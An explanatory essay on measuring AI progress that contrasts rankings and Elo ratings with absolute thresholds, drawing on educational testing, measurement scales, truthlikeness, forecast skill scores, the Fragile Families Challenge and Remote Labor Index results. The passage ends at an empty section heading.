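# Relative rankings and absolute thresholds as measures of AI progress

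## What does a ranking tell you, and what does a threshold tell you?

People who develop, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) judge its progress mainly by rankings and thresholds. A ranking orders systems from best to worst. A system's level is how well it does on a stated task, regardless of how other systems do. A threshold is a fixed level that a system either meets or does not. Most of the scores used for both rankings and thresholds come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

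Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Three systems solve 3, 2 and 1 of them, and three other systems solve 97, 96 and 95. The rankings within the two groups are identical, and so are the gaps between scores. With a threshold of 90, every system in the first group fails and every system in the second passes. A reader who sees only the two rankings cannot tell which group is fit for use, while one who sees only the passes and fails cannot tell how systems within a group differ.

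Anyone with the six scores can work out how the systems rank and which of them pass any given threshold. Knowing the ranking or who passed isn't enough to work out the scores, because many sets of scores produce the same ranking, and a pass at 90 fits any score from 90 to 100. If a company announces only that it came first, readers can't recover the scores from that.

### Three comparisons in the word "progress"

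"Progress" can mean that a system outperforms its current rivals, outperforms its own earlier version, or meets a fixed standard. A typical standard is whether a client would accept the work, which is roughly what the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, tests. A system can progress by one of these measures but not by another. In the invented case below, systems A to D attempt the same 100 tasks each month.

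| Month | A solves | B solves | C solves | D solves | A's rank | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 50 | 30 | not yet released | 2nd | 50 |
| February | 40 | withdrawn | 30 | not yet released | 1st | 40 |
| March | 45 | withdrawn | 30 | 60 | 2nd | 60 |

In February A rises to first place because B's maker has withdrawn B. A itself is unchanged and still solves 40 tasks. In March A's developers improve it to 45 tasks, but it drops back to second because D has entered in first place. Beating every rival is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for improvement. A threshold of 90 does not register A's gain from 40 to 45 either, because all the systems fall below it in all three months.

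A rise in rank is good evidence of improvement only if the same rivals stay on the list, unchanged, and everyone takes the same test. Then, luck in the scoring aside, A can climb only by solving more tasks. But A could also go from solving 31 tasks to 49 and keep the same rank because it still hadn't passed B. In practice, the systems in an AI ranking rarely stay the same. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a population of models a "very volatile" reference point, given the pace of progress.

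The last column of the table tracks the best system available, not the progress of A. It falls from 50 to 40 in February although no system got worse, and it rises to 60 in March because of a new system that has no earlier version to compare with. A chart of the best score over time shows what AI can do at a given date, but not whether any particular product improved. Ranks cannot replace such a chart, because some system is always first, whether or not the field is advancing.

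It is hard to compare a system with its own earlier version when the only evidence is how each performs against other systems. In December 2023 Arena, a website that rates chatbots from users' votes between pairs of answers, separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one. The older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, where higher is better. Arena's staff suggested that users might really have preferred the older version, that the mix of users and prompts might have shifted over the summer, or that the comparison might have been unfair because the older version had left the site in June and had never been compared with models added later. Only the first explanation concerns GPT-4 itself. The staff put the older version back online and paired it directly with its successor, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

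### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Educational testing has had the same argument, and Robert Glaser, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, introduced useful terms for it in a 1963 article. A norm-referenced score compares a test-taker with other test-takers, while a criterion-referenced score compares the test-taker with a fixed description of what must be done. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes Glaser as writing that criterion-referenced scores rest on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced scores on "a relative standard".

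In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, recounted how Glaser came to the idea. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which had limited openings and wanted the strongest applicants. In the late 1950s he worked on programmed instruction, in which pupils go through material in small steps and the designers revise the material until nearly everyone learns it. Pupils then nearly all scored close to full marks, so comparing them became pointless, and Glaser needed a way to report that the teaching had worked.

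Scores also bunch together in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 percent on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. MNIST is therefore nearly useless for ranking those methods, but the same figure shows that they read digits of that kind very well.

Popham gives the example of a class that studies 250 difficult spelling words. A pupil's test score indicates mastery of 90 percent of them, and this criterion-referenced interpretation stays the same whoever else takes the test. The norm-referenced interpretation of the same score might be the 98th percentile, the 78th or the 30th, depending on how well the comparison group spelled. The two interpretations can also differ for whole populations. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* describes a state that could report 60 percent of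 its students above the national average but only 35 percent proficient by its own standards.

Popham insists that these labels describe interpretations of scores, not tests. A school district can build a mathematics test to check three skills and, some years later, use the same questions to draw up tables comparing each pupil with previous pupils. Similarly, one set of AI benchmark results can support both a league table and a pass mark, and the dispute is over which of them supports the conclusion someone wants to draw.

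Researchers also disagree about what "criterion" means, which matters for thresholds. Fulcher and Svalberg argue that the criterion was originally the real-world performance itself, and that the idea did not include a cut score, the mark that divides pass from fail. They cite a 1962 text by Glaser and Klaus in which a machinist counts as an apprentice, a journeyman or a master according to the tasks he can do, a judgement "independent of the performance of others". On their account, testing specialists later reduced the criterion to a number on a scale. Popham agrees that the description of the skill should come first, but concedes that Glaser's 1963 article used the word in both senses. On either history, an AI threshold such as "solves 90 of 100 tasks" is only as informative as the description of the tasks and of how they relate to the job.

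### What kind of number is it?

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation could be measured, and failed to agree. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement means assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale determines which statements about the numbers make sense.

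On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which can be renumbered in any way that preserves the order. An interval scale has equal steps but a conventional zero, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals that between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a count, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Stevens's test is that a scale is not a ratio scale if you can add a constant to every value and it still serves its purpose.

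A ranking of AI systems is an ordinal scale, so it doesn't show how far apart the systems are. The number of tasks solved is a count with a true zero, so a system that solves 60 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 30. But it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, because the extra tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, and a system that solves none of them may do well on simpler work. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's classification of scales from the start. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects in particular to using it to guide the design of statistical software. The test of adding a constant doesn't depend on that dispute, and it determines what the most familiar AI ratings can show.

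### What an Elo rating can show

Those ratings come from chess. Arpad Elo, who taught physics and chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, designed them around the difficulty that chess performances allow "no absolute method of evaluation", as he wrote in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present* (1978). A game yields 1, ½ or 0, and even a tournament total reflects performance only against the players who entered. Elo cited the mile record to show that skill in chess, as in running, improves quickly at first and more slowly later. The first record, in 1865, was 4 minutes 44.3 seconds. Runners took twenty seconds off it within nine years and needed another seventy years to take off twenty more. Because mile races are timed, runners of different generations can be compared even though they never met, but chess results do not make this possible.

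Elo's solution was a number whose differences convert into expected results. In the version now common for AI systems, if system i has rating Ri and system j has rating Rj, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and the probability is 1/2. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the example of ratings of 1200 and 1100, where the stronger system wins about 64 percent of the time. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 10/11, which is about 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1.

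Chess federations update a rating as results come in, because players improve and decline. Arena did the same at first, then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once on the assumption that each system's strength stays fixed. Both methods convert rating differences to probabilities in the same way.

Adding a constant c to every rating changes no prediction, because the exponent becomes ((Rj + c) − (Ri + c))/400 and the two c's cancel. Ratings of 2400 and 2000 give the same prediction as 1400 and 1000, or 400 and 0. By Stevens's test this is not a ratio scale, and Elo classed it as an interval scale. Elo called the numbers attached to any level of chess skill "entirely arbitrary" and explained that 2000 was a reference point inherited from earlier practice. AI researchers choose their own reference points. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot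 arena, uses 1000 and describes it as "only a reference point", while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500.

Because the ratings have no zero, they can't distinguish the two trios at the start, even though one fails almost every task and the other solves almost every task. Suppose the systems in each trio compete in pairs on the 100 tasks. A system wins a task if it alone solves it. If both succeed or both fail, they tie, and a tie counts as half a win. A system's average score against an opponent is then one half plus half the difference between their solution rates. The system that solves 3 tasks therefore scores 0.51 against the one that solves 1, as does the system that solves 97 against the one that solves 95. The rating gap is about 7 points in both cases, and the fitted ratings are the same across the two trios.

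Even a large lead in a ranking doesn't show that the leader's work is good. Human judges often prefer one of two failed answers because it is clearer or comes closer to succeeding, and each such preference counts as a full win. If judges prefer one system's failures to a rival's ten times out of eleven, that system leads by 400 points, even though all of its work may be unusable. A big lead is good evidence that judges will keep choosing the leader over that rival. To learn whether the work is any good, evaluators have to tie the scale to an anchor, a fixed reference point such as a human professional's work.

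Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose three systems have ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, on a scale that sets the average at 1000. A new system then joins, rated 400 points above the leader. The average of the four would be 1125, so the operators subtract 125 from every rating, and the three older systems drop to 975, 875 and 775 even though none of them has changed. Chess officials have long had to watch for rating drift in their pool of players, and Elo treated keeping a rating at roughly the same level of skill from one era to the next as a separate task with its own procedures.

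*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) uses both a ranking and a threshold. AI models designed robots that try to push each other off a raised platform in a physics simulation. To enter the tournament, a robot had to avoid losing a best-of-three series against a passive 342-kilogram block of plastic. This low threshold was the same for every entrant. The tournament then produced ratings, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1539 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 next at 1310. By the rating formula, this 229-point gap gives GPT-6 Astra's robot an expected score of about 79 percent against Claude's. The ratings don't show whether an engineer would think either robot well designed. Tiwary and colleagues advise reading the leaderboard as a measure of competitive design in simulation, not of real-world robotic capability.

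### How machine learning came to rely on rankings

Kenneth Church recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that evaluation "was not a thing" in AI research in the late 1970s. Researchers had promised machine translation and machine vision within a few years and had not delivered, and government funders cut their support. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, at the American defence research agency DARPA, revived funding by making evaluation central to the programme. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek of IBM as the other main figure behind what became known as the common task framework, in which every team works on the same problem with the same public data and the organisers score the results on data the teams have not seen. DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s, first for speech and translation. The textbook *Patterns,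 predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the first widely used machine learning benchmarks to the same years, including the TIMIT speech recordings, which DARPA paid for. Public leaderboards followed, and beating the best previous score became the usual justification for a new method.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as tools built to compare systems, and treats assurance, or establishing when a system is reliable, as a separate reason for testing. The leaderboards of the common task framework do usually print a score beside each rank, so they also report an absolute level of performance. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this score estimates how the model will do on further cases from the same source if the test data are independent of the model, numerous enough and a fair sample of that source. Claims about other kinds of cases need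 separate evidence.

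## Can one wrong answer be less wrong than another?

Anyone who ranks two failed answers assumes that one can be less wrong than the other. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong, but "nine" seems much closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses this example to introduce its subject. Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is the closeness of a statement to the truth. Philosophers have tried to define it since the 1960s and have found it surprisingly hard. Forecasters can measure their errors numerically, but by those measures the less wrong of two forecasts may still be worse than a blind guess.

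### Popper's definition and why it fails

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists can refute theories but can never prove them. On this view, the history of science is largely one false theory replacing another, and it contains progress only if some of these theories are closer to the truth than others. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) quotes Popper's main example. Einstein thought that his own theory of gravity was probably not true but was "a better approximation to truth than Newton's". Popper wanted a definition of closeness to the truth that would let scientists make such claims without talking nonsense.

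His definition compares the consequences of theories, all the statements that follow logically from them. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory under this definition. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof in two halves, which the planets can illustrate.

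Suppose B is "there are nine planets" and A is "there are nine planets and the Earth orbits the Sun". A has a true consequence that B lacks, namely that the Earth orbits the Sun. But A also has a false consequence that B lacks, which is A itself, since there are not nine planets and B does not entail that the Earth orbits the Sun. The same thing happens whenever A entails a truth t that B does not. If f is any falsehood that A entails, then "t and f" is false and follows from A. It cannot follow from B, because then t would follow from B too.

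Dropping a falsehood doesn't help either. Suppose B is now "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" and A is "there are nine planets". A loses a false consequence, but it also loses the consequence "if there are nine planets, they are all made of green cheese". That statement is true because there are not nine planets, and in standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. In general, let g be a falsehood that B entails and A does not, and let f be any falsehood that A entails. "If f, then g" is true and follows from B. It does not follow from A, because A entails f and would then entail g as well.

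The definition also places every false theory further from the truth than a tautology such as "either it is raining or it is not", which conveys nothing about the weather. Popper considered comparing theories only by their true consequences, but then adding any claim to a false theory could never make it worse. For example, "nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as an improvement on "nine planets". Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) reports that Popper reacted to the theorem by denying that a precise definition was necessary, and calls this disappointing.

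### Measuring similarity to the truth

Some later philosophers kept Popper's comparison but restricted which consequences count, to exclude artificial ones like the green cheese conditional. Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead judged a theory by how similar the situation it describes is to the actual one. Tichý's example was weather with three features (hot, rainy and windy), each present or absent, which gives eight possible situations. The distance between two situations is the number of features on which they differ.

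Suppose the truth is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "hot, rainy, not windy" gets one feature wrong, so its distance from the truth is 1, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" is at distance 3. A forecast that leaves some features open covers several possible situations, and one proposal is to average their distances. A tautology covers all eight situations, so its average distance is 1.5. This puts it closer to the truth than the forecast with three errors but further away than the forecast with one. Popper's definition ruled out the second result, because it did not allow a false statement to be closer to the truth than a true one.

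Measures other than the average can rank the same statements differently. "Not hot and not rainy" covers two situations, at distances 2 and 3, so its average is 2.5, which is closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, not windy", at 3. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that also favors specific statements. It adds the distance of the nearest situation covered to the sum of all the distances, then halves the result. The vaguer forecast then gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and the more specific one gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so the more specific one is now closer to the truth.

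### Miller's weather example

Miller raised a more serious difficulty, because it affects even complete forecasts, which require no averaging. Suppose the truth is again hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A gets all three features wrong, and forecast B gets only the temperature wrong. Miller described the same weather with two new terms. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

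| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forecast A | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Forecast B | no | yes | yes | no | no |

A makes three errors and B makes one when the terms are hot, rainy and windy. The counts reverse when the terms are hot, minnesotan and arizonan. A's error about heat cancels out its errors about rain and wind in the two new terms, so A gets both of them right. B is wrong only about heat, so nothing cancels out that error and B gets both new terms wrong.

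Each vocabulary can describe all eight situations, and anyone who knows the answers in one can work them out in the other. The old terms can also be defined from the new ones. Someone who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and would find "rainy" an artificial compound, just as "minnesotan" may seem to us.

Which of two wrong answers is less wrong can depend on how errors are counted. A correct answer is correct either way, because a forecast of hot, rainy and windy makes no errors in either vocabulary. Designers of AI indices face a similar choice when they decide how much each task counts.

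One reply is that heat, rain and wind are real properties of the weather and Miller's combinations are not. Critics object that people would then need to know which properties are real before they could estimate which theory is closer to the truth. Defenders can answer that this is partly a question for science, since real properties should show up in causes and effects. Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies do not express the same propositions, so A and the truth can be as far apart as possible in one vocabulary and close together in the other. This removes the contradiction but creates a serious problem. Two research teams could study the same weather in different vocabularies and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

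When theories predict measured quantities, which theory is closer to the observed values can depend on the variables used. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) discusses a numerical version of the paradox in which the observed values are x = 0 and y = 1. One theory predicts x = 0.100 and y = 1.000, and a second predicts x = 0.150 and y = 1.225, so the first is closer on both. If the same values are converted to p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x, the observed values become 1 and 2, the first theory's predictions become 0.800 and 1.700, and the second theory's become 0.925 and 2.000. The second theory is now closer on both.

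Eyre proposes judging each miss against the uncertainty of the measurements. If the errors in measuring x and y are independent and equally large, the second theory fits about 7.3 times worse than the first. Converting the uncertainties along with the values gives the same ratio for p and q. The ranking then depends on the instruments' errors, which researchers can investigate. If the errors were instead independent and equally large in p and q, the second theory would fit better. Eyre accepts that the solution fails if observations and predictions are both exact, but regards that case as irrelevant to science.

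For practical decisions, the purpose often determines what to count. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has reason to care about rain but not about whether the weather is minnesotan, so B is the better forecast for that person. This justifies calling B less wrong for that use, but not in general.

### The best of a bad lot

Even when everyone agrees on how to count errors, the least wrong answer may be far from right. Bas van Fraassen used this point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) to argue against inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever theory best explains the evidence. Scientists can compare only the theories someone has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, they also need a reason to think that one of the theories they compared is true.

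Peter Lipton replied in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that scientists need background theories, such as theories about what their instruments detect, to rank new ones. If the rankings are reliable, the background theories must be roughly true. But scientists also chose those theories because they were the best available at the time. So anyone who accepts that scientists rank theories reliably must also accept that the best available theory is often close to the truth.

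Lipton's reply is good when the ranking draws on the same body of knowledge that produced the candidates, but much weaker when the judge has an answer key. A teacher with the correct answers can reliably rank three exam scripts that all deserve to fail, because the teacher's knowledge does not come from the pupils. Many AI benchmarks also have an answer key, so the reply gives little support to the models that lead them.

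Lipton also pointed out that either a theory or its denial must be true, so comparing the two is already an absolute judgement. In practice, the denial rarely makes predictions definite enough to test. Forecasters have a more workable method, which is to include a competitor whose quality they know.

### Scores against a baseline and scores against rivals

Suppose an event happens after forecaster A gave it a probability of 40 percent and forecaster B gave it 20 percent. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* defines the Brier score as the mean squared error of probability forecasts. The score counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A's squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and B's is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so A did better. But someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25, better than either.

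But a single event is weak evidence about a forecaster. If events of this kind happen 40 percent of the time, a forecaster who always answers 40 percent will have an average score of 0.24 over many of them, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Always answering 20 percent will give an average of 0.28. A may therefore have given the best possible forecast and been unlucky.

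A skill score expresses the comparison with a baseline as one number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

| Forecast | Squared error | Skill against 50 percent | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 percent | 0.36 | −0.44 | −0.92 |
| B, 20 percent | 0.64 | −1.56 | −1.61 |
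| Uninformed, 50 percent | 0.25 | 0 | −0.69 |

The log score is an alternative to squared error. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, defines it as the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, the best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance gets minus infinity.

The two rules always give the same ranking on a single yes-or-no event, but they may give different rankings over several events. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster C gave them 90 percent and 5 percent, and forecaster D gave both 30 percent. C has the better mean squared error, 0.456 against 0.49. D has the better mean log score, −1.20 against −1.55, because the log rule penalizes C's 5 percent severely. As with Miller's weather, the order depends on how errors are counted. Both rules still rank C and D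 below someone who gave both events 50 percent.

The choice of baseline matters too. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which advises on how to check weather forecasts, lists three common ones: random chance, persistence (conditions stay as they are) and climatology (the long-run record). A baseline is needed because a forecaster can be very accurate without much skill where the weather is steady. Suppose an event happens on 10 percent of days and a forecaster's mean squared error is 0.15. The forecaster's skill is 0.40 measured against a constant forecast of 50 percent, which has an error of 0.25, but −0.67 against a constant forecast of 10 percent, which has an average error of 0.09. Even a highly accurate forecast may be of little use, as in the group's example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

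Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, and its Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Both build on the log score. Before any rescaling, A's log score is 0.69 higher than B's but 0.22 lower than the uninformed forecast's. If only A and B competed, A would have a positive Peer score and a negative Baseline score.

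The Peer score has the advantage of allowing for hard questions, on which everyone does badly, because it compares forecasters who faced the same question. The uninformed baseline is, as Metaculus acknowledges, "pretty easy to beat", so a positive Baseline score may not mean much. But if everyone improved equally, Peer scores, like Elo ratings, would stay the same, and only Baseline scores would rise.

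### The Fragile Families Challenge

A 2017 competition among social scientists shows that the top-ranked entry can still be far from accurate. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition, which used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. They also received the actual outcomes for half of the families to build their models with. The organisers kept the rest for scoring, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

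The score was one minus the ratio of a submission's squared error to the squared error from predicting the average for everyone. This is a skill score with the average as its baseline. Freiesleben and Zezulka report best scores of about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoff. A score of 0.19 means the squared error was 19 percent lower than the baseline's, which makes the typical error only about 10 percent lower.

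The organisers also ran a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It outperformed many of the submissions. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues calculated how much the winners improved on this model for the three yes-or-no outcomes in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025). The score rose from 0.009 to 0.028 for layoff, from 0.014 to 0.044 for eviction, and from 0.049 to just 0.050 for job training.

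By that measure, the winners improved most on eviction. Domingue and colleagues' own measure, which converts better predictions into expected winnings from a bet, shows the largest gain on layoff, twice the gain on eviction. The two measures rank the submissions within each outcome in almost the same order, and both show that all the gains were small.

The ranking was fragile. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that when the organisers repeatedly resampled the test families, the leading model for grades changed more than half the time. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the true values. Most teams had made similar predictions and were wrong about the same families.

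A low score does not prove that the winners' methods were poor. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) divide squared error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between a prediction and the true average outcome for people who look identical in the data. Irreducible error is the variation among those people, which no method can reduce without different data or a different task. They interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the variation came from. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 and reported 1.75. In the term that counted, he had attended an online school from his family's basement, where he often played video games, and nothing recorded by age nine could have shown this.

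So the winners may have come close to the best that anyone could do with these data. Nobody knows how close, because 4,242 families are few for 12,942 variables. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the results do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same measure.

A child-protection agency deciding whether to act on such predictions faces the same errors whichever explanation is right. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the setting, and whether a complex model outperforms a simple one or a human expert by enough to justify its cost.

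## If a system beats its rivals and still fails the task, has it improved?

The system may have improved, but beating its rivals doesn't show that it has. To find out, someone has to give an older and a newer system the same tasks under the same conditions and see which comes closer to finishing them. The Fragile Families Challenge ran only once, so it could not show change over time. Since 2025, two groups of researchers have tested successive AI systems on real work tasks, checking both how the systems compare and whether the results are good enough to use.

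### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index* that they bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects after checking them. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost $143,991. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a system that scored 100 percent might be worse than people at some remote work.

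The systems tested are agents, which are AI models running in software that lets them use tools and files. An agent receives the brief and input files for each project. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so it measures how often a system meets a threshold.

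Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for one overall judgement instead.

Judges also compare two agents' work on the same project, with the professional's work for reference. They choose the higher-quality work if both agents have succeeded, and otherwise the work closer to what a client would accept. These choices produce an Elo rating, on a scale that puts the professionals at 1000.

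The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether to accept the work, but almost all of it failed, and two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of work that the judges had accepted, which protects against undeserved passes but not against undeserved failures. Judges agreed less often when choosing between two agents. They gave the same answer 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, but picked opposite winners only 5.9 percent of the time.

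### The first results

The table shows the results at launch. The number of accepted projects follows from the published rates.

| Agent | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |

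Manus, the leading agent, failed 234 of 240 projects. The six it completed were cheap, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 percent of the value of the set. Across all the agents, judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

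Only four projects separate first place from last. Six successes out of 240 are compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 5 percent, so luck could explain much of the ranking. The Elo ratings draw more information from the failures, because judges compare the agents even on projects that neither completed. Manus leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 98 points, which means judges should prefer its work about 64 percent of the time. The difference in quality is noticeable, but a client would reject most of the work from either agent.

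Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the ratings that models were improving steadily and that newer ones generally did better. The ratings support this only loosely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, came last, but ChatGPT agent, from July, rated higher than GPT-5, from August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, although by fewer than 20 points. Yet ChatGPT agent completed only three projects, while the other two completed four and five. Its failed projects may have come closer to success than theirs, but the difference between such small counts could easily be chance.

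The ratings also poorly predict how often an agent will succeed. By the usual formula, Manus's 491-point deficit against the professionals implies an expected score of 5.6 percent, more than double its actual automation rate.

### From 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent of the projects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent. The previous best was 4.17 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

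Some reports from that month, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give 16.1 percent for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that only 218 of the 240 projects could go to the judges before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1 percent figure fits 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8 percent fits 38 out of 240, so the lower figure probably comes from a later count of the full set. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent and still come first.

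By November the best result had risen to 41.3 percent. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Claude Fable 5.2 completed that share of projects, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. On 240 projects, 41.3 percent is 99 successes, compared with six for the best agent about a year earlier. Luck in the choice of projects cannot explain a difference of that size. Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as its nearest rival in the comparison but still failed the majority.

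Pass marks hide some of this improvement. The July report shows three projects in detail: a new design for an engagement ring, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety describes Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier AI attempts and its floor plan as the strongest of the three models', but says a client would not accept any of its three pieces as finished work. The ring, for example, had crudely rounded prongs. The automation rate therefore counts it as a failure, the same as an empty file.

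### Better models or better conditions?

The test conditions changed between October and July, as well as the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. In July the limit was $50, and $150 for Fable 5 because Anthropic charges more for it. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. The models also ran in the coding software that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers, with a tool added for operating graphical programs.

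The testers added a second agent to act as a critic. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results but gives no figure. Choices about an agent's setup can matter. In the launch results, GPT-5 completed four projects through a command line but only two through a graphical desktop, though these are very small numbers.

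The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects changes in models, software and budgets. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence about models, because both come from Anthropic and ran in the same software in the same month. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5's spending limit was three times as high, but the testers set the limits so that neither model would reach them on too many projects. The most likely main reason for the gap is therefore that Fable 5 is a better model.

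The cause of an improvement matters to someone who wants to know whether the next model will be better, because developers can also add a critic or a larger budget to an old model. It may not matter to a client, who gets the whole system.

### Tests at Epoch AI

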